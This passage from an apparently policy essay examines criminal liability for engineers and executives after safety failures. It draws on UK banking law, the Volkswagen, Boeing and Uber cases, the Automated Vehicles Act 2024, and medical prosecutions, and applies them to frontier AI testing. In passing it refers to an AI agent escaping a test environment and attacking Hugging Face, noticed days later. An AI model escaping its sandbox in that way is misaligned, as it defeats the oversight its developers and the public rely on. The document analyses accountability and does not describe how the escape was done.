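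Personal fines can also fail to punish the individual if someone else pays them. British regulators forbid firms to pay or insure fines that the regulators impose on individuals. American law is looser. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. An executive convicted of negligence might well qualify, but one who knowingly broke the law should not.

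Directors' insurance usually pays for a legal defence, at least until a court finds deliberate wrongdoing. CMS's *The Banking Standards Report* alerted these insurers to the planned British offence. Defence costs can decide a case. Black and Kershaw contrast two cases to show how much it matters whether the employer will pay for the defence. In 2012 the regulator fined Peter Cummings, a former HBOS executive, £500,000 and banned him from senior posts, while a tribunal overturned a £100,000 fine against John Pottage of UBS. Leaving defendants without lawyers would be unfair, but a legislature could make executives repay their employer for the defence if convicted.

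Nobody can serve a prison sentence or a ban on someone else's behalf, but employers can weaken the deterrent effect of both by paying more to people who accept the risk.

### Studies of punishment and compliance

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed several decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime than that the severity of the sentence does. One study he discusses found that young people's offending in Florida barely fell when they turned 18, although courts then start treating them as adults and expected sentences rise sharply. But severity does sometimes matter. Another study estimated that California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by roughly a fifth among people who faced 25 years to life for their next serious offence.

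Most of this research concerns street crime. Executives have more to lose and more time to think, so prison might deter them more than it deters a teenager. But they are also used to judging risks, and may notice when no one has gone to prison under a law.

*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. It found little clear effect from punishment alone. Regular inspections combined with advice to companies looked more promising, and a mixture of measures produced the best results. The review is good evidence against relying on one harsh law. But the studies varied in method and type of offence, and few tested what happens when individual executives face prison, so the review provides little evidence on whether prison adds anything to a system that already has inspectors.

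The economist Matthew Johnson used a stronger design to study a narrower question. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), he examined press releases from the US workplace safety agency, which in 2009 began to publicise violations with penalties above roughly $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below this cutoff were probably much alike, so he could compare what happened at other workplaces near each group. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. He calculated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

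Johnson's study covered news of real, recent violations, and nearby companies could easily imagine being next. Section 36 has never produced such news. Black and Kershaw expected its effect to fade if prosecutors never used it or tried and lost.

### A few companies and a harm that may happen once

The few frontier developers watch each other closely, so the others would hear of a published penalty against one of them within hours. That should make publicity at least as effective as it was in Johnson's study. But penalties against so few companies would be rare, and executives could dismiss each one as another company's peculiar mistake. A regulator would therefore need to inspect often and publish small breaches as well as large ones.

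The race between developers weakens deterrence. An executive may see a huge gain from skipping a test if they believe that the first company to build a much more powerful model will dominate the industry. They may also believe that a less careful rival will win if they stop. A likely penalty that applies to every developer reduces this second concern, because a company that runs the test then loses less ground to its competitors. It does little about rivals in countries without such a law.

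The greatest difficulty for a law like section 36 is a harm that may happen only once. People normally learn how likely punishment is by seeing others caught, and legislators learn which rules work by seeing them fail. Neither can happen before the first catastrophe. Someone who thinks their model might cause one may also reason that a trial would then be a minor concern. The evidence therefore favours frequent, moderate penalties for missing a required safety step, with prison for reckless or knowing breaches even if no harm follows. Section 36 applies only after a bank fails, and it had no recorded prosecutions in its first eight years, although British banking has a long history of failures to learn from and AI catastrophes have none.

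A criminal case can also delay the release of facts that others could learn from. The Commission worried that a possible prosecution would keep the facts of a bank's failure out of public view. It wanted prosecutors to decide whether to prosecute within twelve months of a successful civil case against the bank. AI developers would need some facts much sooner, since several of them may be running similar tests at the same time.

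### Driving away careful people

Opponents of the British offence predicted that good people would refuse senior jobs. In *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (CMS Law-Now, 2013), the law firm CMS asked why any competent person would accept one given such "disciplinary mantraps". In 2014 newspapers reported that a director of HSBC's British arm was resigning over the new rules. In the Treasury's recent consultation, several firms again said the regime deterred candidates, particularly Americans. The Treasury did not report how many candidates had turned down jobs. The same firms also complained about slow approvals and British limits on bonuses, so accountability was only one of the reasons.

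Black and Kershaw argue that punishing managers for negligence gives the most cautious people the most reason to refuse the job, because they worry that a court will judge a reasonable decision harshly after it goes wrong. People who enjoy risk will still apply, so a law intended to make banks safer could leave risk-takers running them. Black and Kershaw preferred recklessness as the standard partly for this reason, since a careful person can be fairly sure of never consciously ignoring a serious danger.

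The danger that criminal liability will drive skilled people away may be greater in AI than in banking, because relatively few people have the necessary skills and most of them could easily find other work. The people who sign safety assessments would be the easiest to prosecute, because their names are on the forms. If they faced prison for honest mistakes, a sensible researcher might move to a team that only makes models more capable, where nobody has to sign anything. Developers could also move risky tests abroad.

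Britain's approach avoids some of this by limiting the crime to senior managers, whose responsibilities the regime defines in advance. An AI law could do the same, and cover the chief executive and the head of research as well as the head of safety. It could also apply to any company that sells its models in the country, wherever it tests them, although investigators would find it harder to get evidence from abroad.

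Limiting the crime to senior managers has a drawback because, as Black and Kershaw observe, managers can make their preferences known without telling anyone to break a rule. A chief executive who keeps repeating that a model must ship on Thursday may never learn which test the team skipped, and under section 36 a manager who is unaware of the risk is not guilty. The regulators' power to penalise a manager for failing to take reasonable steps is more useful in such a case, because it does not require awareness.

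An AI version of section 36 would not apply to any of the four versions of the engineer, because a test engineer is not a senior manager. It could apply to an executive who cut the budget for network checks after reading a warning, if a disaster followed. Under rules like those for ordinary bank staff, a regulator could ban the engineer who signed a false form knowing that the environment was open. It could fine the one who suspected this and perhaps the one who signed from habit, but it would have no grounds to penalize the careful engineer.

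## Volkswagen, Boeing and Uber: who was prosecuted

British banks must record in advance which manager is responsible for what. Most makers of complex products keep no such record, so investigators have to work out who was responsible after something goes wrong. Large teams built Volkswagen's emissions software, the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's self-driving test car, as they do frontier AI models. Courts have convicted several Volkswagen managers, including one who sat on a management board. Nobody at Boeing was convicted after two crashes that killed 346 people. When the Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged only the woman in the driver's seat.

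### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and found it could not both meet the new pollution limits and attract enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. After researchers published the discrepancy in 2014, employees misled regulators for more than 18 months about its cause. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

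James Liang, an engineer, calibrated the software to recognise the American tests. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act, and received 40 months in prison even after credit for helping the investigation (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*). The judge also fined him $200,000, ten times what prosecutors had requested, and hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives (Amwal Al Ghad, *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case*).

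Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in the United States, received 84 months in prison. By his own account, he learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. That August, on instructions from management, he met regulators twice and concealed the real reason for the high emissions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. His sentence was more than twice Liang's, although he had not built the device and had lied about it for only a few months. However, Schmidt was more senior, and he admitted a second offence and obstructing justice.

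American prosecutors indicted five other managers and employees with Schmidt, and in 2018 they charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive. Germany does not generally extradite its citizens to the United States, and Schmidt was arrested only because he had travelled to Miami.

German courts have convicted people higher up in the company. On 26 May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) lists their sentences by position, and *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) names two of the managers. A Munich court had already convicted Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi.

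| Person | Position | Country | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | United States | 3 years 4 months; $200,000 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Former head of the US environmental office | United States | 7 years; $400,000 |
| Jens Hadler | Former head of diesel engine development | Germany | 4 years 6 months |
| Hanno Jelden | Former head of drive electronics | Germany | 2 years 7 months |
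| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Former head of development on the Volkswagen brand's board | Germany | 1 year 3 months, suspended |
| Unnamed | Former head of department | Germany | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Rupert Stadler | Former chief executive of Audi | Germany | 1 year 9 months, suspended; €1.1 million |

The Braunschweig judges held each defendant guilty from the moment he knew about the software, according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), a German news agency report. That approach tends to favour senior people, who often learn of a scheme late. The Munich court convicted Stadler, who had not ordered the manipulation, because he stopped selling the cars much too late. His conviction became final in December 2025 (wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig*).

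Winterkorn denies responsibility, and the court has provisionally halted his case because of his health. He agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million in a civil settlement, while the company says the scandal cost it roughly €33 billion (*Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*).

The four Braunschweig defendants have appealed, and another trial began there on 24 November 2026. Six former managers and employees are accused of knowing about the software and failing to stop production. Hearings could run until December 2028, 13 years after the scandal broke. Prosecutors are also pursuing more than 30 people for allegedly giving false evidence in the diesel trials, according to *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*.

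### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS to help compensate for them. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, readings from a single faulty sensor caused MCAS to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His job included telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the MAX differed from its predecessor, so the agency could decide how much training pilots needed. Prosecutors alleged that he discovered an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it, and that the FAA then removed every mention of MCAS from its training report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* lists four counts of wire fraud, each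 punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts.

The judge dismissed the aircraft parts counts before trial, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Forkner of the rest in less than two hours. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. One of the prosecution's main exhibits was a message in which he said he had misled regulators unknowingly (CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). That statement fits poorly with a fraud charge, which requires intent to deceive.

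Boeing itself came close to a conviction. In 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024 prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. Under the Trump administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, and Boeing agreed instead to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted the company.

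O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse. He had earlier said that Boeing's crime might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", and he wrote that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

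### The decisions behind the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the six seconds before the impact.

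The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

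The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision. It was designed not to brake hard in that situation, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gently.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Both companies believed the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

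Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while General Motors' Cruise used two. Cameras recorded Uber's operators, but the company rarely checked the footage. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode and had never received a reprimand.

A court deciding who was responsible for the death would have to ask the same things about each decision:

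| Decision | Who made it | What they knew | Would another choice have saved Herzberg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not planning for jaywalkers, and discarding an object's path when its label changed | Uber's engineers and whoever approved the design | The system was unfinished and would make mistakes | Probably |
| Delaying emergency braking and not braking hard if a crash was unavoidable | Uber's engineers and whoever approved the design | The car would depend on the operator | Possibly |
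| Switching off Volvo's braking | Uber, with Volvo's cooperation | This removed a backup, but the systems might conflict | Probably |
| Using one operator instead of two | Uber's managers | Nobody else in the car would be watching | Possibly |
| Rarely checking the recordings | Uber's managers | The cameras could reveal distraction | Possibly |
| Looking away from the road | Vasquez | Her job was to watch it | Probably |

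The evidence for the last column varies in strength. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The effect of the one-second delay is less certain. The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg when its software detected the emergency. If it had immediately braked at seven metres per second squared, the most its software allowed, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive, instead of 39 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have helped much less.

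Several people could therefore have prevented the death, but Vasquez is the only one named in the public record. There is also little in the record about what any particular engineer or manager knew. Without evidence of what that person knew, a prosecutor cannot tell whether whoever removed the second operator ignored a warning or honestly believed that one operator was enough.

### Why prosecutors charged the driver

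The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to the first office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

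Arizona law suggests some likely reasons why Uber wasn't charged. Criminal negligence there requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and the state had no detailed safety rules for testing self-driving cars by which to judge Uber's conduct. To convict a company of most serious crimes, prosecutors must also show that a director or senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. Uber could have argued that its design relied on an attentive operator and that Vasquez wasn't attentive. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. The report might not have changed her mind, since the NTSB found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's poor safety culture was a contributing factor.

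In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, which is a higher degree of fault than negligent homicide requires, but it does not require a death.

Prosecutors had a legitimate case against Vasquez. She knew her job was to watch the road, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police had called the crash "entirely avoidable". But they also had much better evidence against her than against anyone else, because a camera had recorded her eyes throughout the journey. There was no such recording of the meetings at which Uber decided that one operator was enough.

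### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome when many people contribute to it. Sometimes this is difficult only because the evidence is poor. At Volkswagen, some people clearly knew the software was illegal, but witnesses disagreed about who. Engineers testified that they had warned of the consequences, while their superiors said nobody had ever discussed anything illegal, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal*. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said that many people had developed the engines and that some who played key roles were not on trial. More documents and more truthful witnesses would have made it easier to establish who knew.

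In Tempe, more evidence might not have been enough to convict an Uber engineer or manager. Engineers could accept weak emergency braking because an operator was there to brake. Managers could remove the second operator partly because a new tablet had made the remaining operator's job simpler. Each decision may have looked defensible to the person who made it, but together they left Herzberg's life dependent on one bored person's attention. The combination could be grossly careless even if no single decision was, but a criminal court cannot add up small faults by different people to convict one of them.

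A better approach is to ask who was responsible for reviewing the combination. Fortune reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, so possibly no one was. Leaving that job unassigned is a decision, and it is easier to trace to the top of a company than a line of code is. The law can have companies name a responsible executive in advance, as British banks do, or hold managers liable for failing to prevent a violation, as the US Clean Water Act does.

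AI developers have the same difficulty. One engineer may leave monitoring off because they think the sandbox is secure, while another accepts a less secure sandbox because they think someone is monitoring it. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, but if nobody compares them, the test can still be reckless.

### Deceit is easier to prosecute than careless design

In all of the Volkswagen convictions, the wrongdoing was deceit. Boeing's alleged crime was also deceit, in what it told the FAA. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with letting the aircraft's safety depend on one sensor. Uber made several questionable design decisions, but nobody accused it of lying to a regulator about them, and it faced no criminal charge.

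One reason is that a jury can check a statement against the facts more easily than it can judge a design. The same is true of AI developers' safety statements. Proving that someone knowingly lied also proves most of the mental element. Prosecutors don't need to show that the lie caused any deaths, although in Boeing's case the victims' families did establish a connection. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that would have prevented both crashes.

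Forkner's acquittal shows that a charge of deceit can fail if the defendant may not have known the truth. People can also be convicted for carelessness alone. Edward Hanousek went to prison over an uncovered pipeline, and Vasquez's conviction did not depend on a lie. Italian courts convicted Mauro Moretti, a former head of the state railway group, without requiring proof of deceit. His case concerned a 2009 derailment in Viareggio that killed 32 people after an axle broke on a gas train.

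These exceptions involve watching a road, protecting a pipe and running a railway, where people broadly agree on what counts as taking care. The pattern is therefore strongest for new designs, which have no settled standard of care. Frontier AI mostly lacks one too.

A prosecution that relies on deceit is hard to bring against a company that never looked for the danger, because the company has nothing to hide. Uber could not have concealed a study of distracted operators if it had never done one. A law against lying therefore works properly only if another law requires companies to collect information about dangers.

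### Blame and the person nearest the event

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. The operator protects the system and the company that built it, as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers. Vasquez fits the description well. Forkner fits it less well because he had left Boeing before the first crash, but he was the person closest to the FAA's decision on training. Malay Mail's *Former Boeing pilot acquitted in trial over 737 MAX* (2022) noted that he was the only individual facing prosecution.

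Blame tends to fall on junior staff for several reasons. They carry out the last step, which usually leaves the clearest record. Their superiors can say that they delegated the work or never heard about the problem. The company also has an interest in describing a failure as one employee's mistake rather than a fault in how it is run.

Volkswagen is the main counterexample to the pattern of prosecuting the people closest to the failure. German courts convicted a board member and the head of Audi. The Braunschweig defendants complained that they were scapegoats, but that is hard to accept from people who ran whole departments. Moretti was also prosecuted, though he was far removed from the broken axle. In Hanousek's case, prosecutors charged the supervisor and not the digger operator.

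Rank seems to have affected the punishment. The highest-ranking defendant in Braunschweig received the shortest sentence, and Stadler avoided prison, while Liang served time in the United States. But sentences in the two countries are hard to compare, because American courts generally impose longer ones and Stadler confessed. Hadler, a senior manager, also received a longer sentence than Liang. Blame seems to fall more on whoever investigators can most easily connect to a wrongful act and bring before a court than on the most junior person.

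At a frontier developer, that person would often be the engineer who started the run or the one on call when the alert came. In the Hugging Face case, the staff who advised in June that there was no need to stop the test would be more exposed to prosecution than anyone who set the schedule or the security budget. If a criminal law named no executives, prosecutors could easily charge staff like these, as they charged the safety driver in the Uber case.

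### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's criminal law for self-driving cars focuses on deceit. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving vehicle behaves and give the government information about its safety. The company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have provided. A more serious offence applies if someone then dies or is seriously injured in an incident of the kind that the missing information concerned. Individuals can go to prison for either offence, and the maximum sentence is much longer for the more serious one.

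The Act addresses the problem of many hands by requiring the company to nominate an individual to answer for its safety information. The company, that individual, and senior managers who consented to the offence or connived at it can all be guilty. Prosecutors do not have to find a single employee who knew everything. The company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, much as it could under the failure-to-prevent offence that Slabe proposed for AI.

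A similar law for aircraft would have changed the Boeing case. Forkner's defence was that the engineers never told him about the change to MCAS. Under the British approach, that might have cleared him but would have hurt Boeing, which would have had to explain why its own pilot didn't know. The two crashes could also have made the more serious offence apply, because they involved MCAS, which the FAA had not been told enough about.

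The Act would have made little difference in the Tempe case. It defines a self-driving vehicle as one that nobody needs to monitor in order to intervene immediately, which excludes a test car with a safety driver. It protects the person in the driver's seat of an authorised vehicle from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but Vasquez would not have had that protection because her job was to monitor the car.

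The Act also does not make it a crime to put a badly designed car on the road if the company has described it honestly. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, but the threat of prison is mainly for dishonesty. That division is sensible while the technology's safety standards are still developing. In 2025 the government expected the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027, so there have been no prosecutions to show whether the offences work.

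An equivalent law for frontier AI could punish a developer that gave a regulator false test results, with a heavier penalty if the concealed danger later caused deaths. The basic offence would apply even if no harm resulted.

If the engineer's form went to a regulator under such a law, the engineer who knew the test environment was open would resemble Schmidt and be the easiest to convict. The company would also have to defend itself over the false forms signed by the engineer who suspected this and the engineer who signed from habit, though the one who signed from habit would resemble Vasquez, the last person who could have prevented the harm. The careful engineer would have a due diligence defence even if the hidden defect made the form false.

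## Prosecution and speaking up in medicine, aviation and AI companies

Laws against misleading a safety regulator, such as Britain's for self-driving cars, are useful only if someone inside the company finds the danger and reports it. Supporters of criminal liability expect the threat of prison to make engineers refuse unsafe instructions, put objections on record or contact a regulator. Opponents expect it to make engineers hide their mistakes, companies avoid tests that might produce bad news, and everyone speak only through lawyers.

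Both predictions can be right because they concern different times. Before a test starts, an objection protects the person who makes it, because the record shows that a manager who overrules it knowingly took the risk. English prosecutors already reason this way about hospital deaths. Their guidance treats ignoring colleagues' warnings of serious danger as a sign of greater fault, as Griffiths (2026) explains in *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter*. After something has gone wrong, though, the person responsible comes close to confessing by reporting it.

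### Self-incrimination and immunity

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in a criminal case, so an engineer can refuse to answer investigators' questions. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a company has no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it added that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee.

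The Fifth Amendment also doesn't protect the contents of documents that people wrote voluntarily. An engineer can stay silent about why they signed a form, but prosecutors can read the form, the team's messages and the engineer's own incident report. Talking to the company's lawyers is also risky, because the confidentiality of those conversations belongs to the company, which can give it up to win leniency for itself. A private employer can usually dismiss someone who refuses to answer its questions. The law therefore protects an engineer who says nothing to the police much better than one who writes a frank account for colleagues.

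Legislators can change this by granting immunity. Full immunity rules out any prosecution for the conduct someone reports. Use immunity is narrower. It stops prosecutors from using the report or anything they discovered through it, but they can still bring charges based on evidence they obtained independently.

Under American law, the person in charge of a ship or industrial site must report an oil spill immediately or face up to five years in prison. That person receives use immunity, which means prosecutors can't use the report against them except to prove that it was false. Joseph Hazelwood, the captain of the Exxon Valdez, radioed the Coast Guard in 1989 that he had run aground and was leaking oil. An Alaskan appeals court overturned his conviction for negligent discharge because the evidence had come from his report. The state's supreme court disagreed in 1993, reasoning that the authorities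 would inevitably have discovered such a large spill. An escaped AI agent is easier to miss than a spill of that size. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until six days after the attack on Hugging Face, so use immunity could protect an engineer more than it protected Hazelwood.

American antitrust prosecutors are more generous. Only the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can receive full immunity. After prosecutors made this policy more predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The policy works because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. Five engineers who all saw an open connection would have a similar reason to confess quickly, but an engineer who alone knew about it would not.

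### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and British doctors

In England and Wales, a doctor can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter even if they didn't notice the danger to the patient. The conduct must be "truly exceptionally bad", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), a review led by the surgeon Sir Norman Williams.

Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011 after Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, misdiagnosed him and failed to reassess him properly. The hospital was short of staff that day and had technical failures. A jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015 (ITV News, *Hospitals should be scrutinised as part of investigations into doctors*, 2019). A tribunal suspended her from practice, but the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, wanted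 a heavier penalty. The High Court struck her off the medical register in January 2018, and the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used her written reflections against her. British doctors write these reflections to learn from their work, including their mistakes. Her medical defence organisation said the jury never saw her reflective statement, but Williams's panel heard that some clinicians had stopped recording reflections because they feared incriminating themselves.

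The General Medical Council's *Independent review of gross negligence manslaughter and culpable homicide* (2019), led by the surgeon Leslie Hamilton, found the same reluctance a year later and reported that some people described the mood as "toxic fear". The GMC had promised never to ask for doctors' reflections when investigating them, but many doctors didn't believe it, and the promise did not bind the criminal courts.

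Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that the GMC had asked the government to consider making doctors' reflections legally privileged, so that no court could use them. Williams's panel rejected the idea because no other profession has such a privilege and because courts should be able to see any relevant evidence. It also thought reflections were more likely to help a doctor's case than to harm it. That is reasonable reassurance for most doctors, but it does little for a doctor who has written down a serious mistake.

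Health professionals' fear of prosecution was much greater than the risk. Between 1994 and 2018, prosecutors charged 47 of them with gross negligence manslaughter, about two a year. Courts convicted 23 and later overturned four of the convictions. Griffiths examined 192 investigations from 2007 to 2018 and found that many involved conscious wrongdoing, often in prisons, care homes and mental health services. The typical suspect was not an overworked doctor who had made a slip. But investigations are much more common than trials, so a doctor can reasonably dread one even though it will probably end without a charge. From 2013 the Crown Prosecution Service was involved in 151 cases against health professionals, and only seven had led to a prosecution by the time of Williams's review.

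### Whether British staff reported less

Surveys from the time mostly measured doctors' fears. In a survey by the BMA (2018), the main doctors' union, 55% of doctors worried about being unfairly blamed for errors caused by failings in the system, and about three-quarters were cautious about recording reflections in case what they wrote was used against them. These answers are good evidence that doctors were anxious and some evidence that they wrote less, but they don't show how many mistakes went unreported.

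Other evidence suggests that professional habits persisted. Doctors' confidence in the GMC fell while Bawa-Garba was off the register and later partly recovered, but their stated intentions to reflect or raise concerns did not change. Those intentions may not match what doctors actually did.

Official counts come closer to showing whether reporting fell. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2020) recorded 2,154,315 incidents in England in the year to September 2019, 8.2% more than in the previous year. Reporting clearly did not collapse after the outcry over Bawa-Garba. But staff in every health profession file these reports, and almost three-quarters concern incidents that harmed nobody. The earlier year also included the High Court's decision to strike her off, so the figures do not compare reporting before and after the outcry.

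By contrast, reports of incidents that caused a death, the only kind that can lead to a manslaughter charge, fell by 9.2%, from 4,717 to 4,283. Fewer such deaths may have occurred, or staff may have become warier of reporting them. The counts don't show which, and NHS England and NHS Improvement themselves warn against treating a rise or fall in reports as a change in safety.

### RaDonda Vaught and American nurses

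In 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, mistakenly gave a patient, Charlene Murphey, a drug that killed her. Vaught needed the sedative Versed, but the computerised medicine cabinet listed it under another name. She overrode the cabinet's restrictions, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She reported the error immediately.

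Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 a jury convicted her of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide, and of neglecting an impaired adult. A judge gave her three years' probation. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), by ISMP, an American institute for medication safety, objected that prosecutors had repeatedly used her frank account against her and predicted that other nurses would report fewer errors.

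ISMP also argued that prosecutors had confused ignoring a rule with ignoring a risk. They could show that Vaught had bypassed safeguards, but not that she had realised she was endangering anyone. Nurses at her hospital overrode the cabinet every day, and had given Murphey almost two dozen medicines that way in the days before her death. The institute is a committed critic of the verdict, but its objection matters for any AI law that punishes people for knowingly breaking a rule. If a whole team routinely bypasses a check, the engineer on duty when this causes harm has knowingly broken the rule without feeling that anything was wrong.

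But criminal investigators can sometimes uncover what an institution would rather keep private. Vanderbilt did not report the cause of the death to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip the following year. Prosecutors tried the person who had spoken up and never charged the hospital, yet the criminal investigation helped bring the facts into the open. *A failure in the medication delivery system* drew on public records, including the state investigators' report, to recommend safety changes, and Henry Ford Health, another hospital group, used the case to improve its own procedures.

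The evidence that the verdict frightened nurses is detailed but narrow. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses from one hospital in the months after the verdict. All eight thought that publicity about errors might affect whether nurses reported them promptly. Some said they would no longer act on a doctor's spoken order and would wait for a written one, even if this made the patient wait. Supporters of personal liability hope it will lead nurses to refuse unsafe shortcuts like this, but the refusals also delayed care.

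*Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) likewise described a loss of faith among nurses. A just culture is a reporting system that spares honest mistakes and punishes only serious disregard of risk.

Actual reports seem to have risen at two large hospital groups, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, over the year covered by Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* Hackensack's safety chief thought staff had more time to file reports as COVID-19 eased, and the group had also made reporting easier and begun to reward it. Cleveland Clinic credited its own safety programme. Reporting might have risen faster without the conviction. The figures come from two employers with a reason to advertise their openness, so they are weak evidence that prosecution is harmless. But they count against the prediction that one conviction would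 silence the profession.

A broader research review, *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, found support for both predictions. Fear of punishment led some nurses to report more errors and keep fuller records to protect themselves, but hospitals with a culture of blame had poor reporting. Both findings can be true if staff document their correct actions and hide their mistakes.

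### Aviation's protected reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

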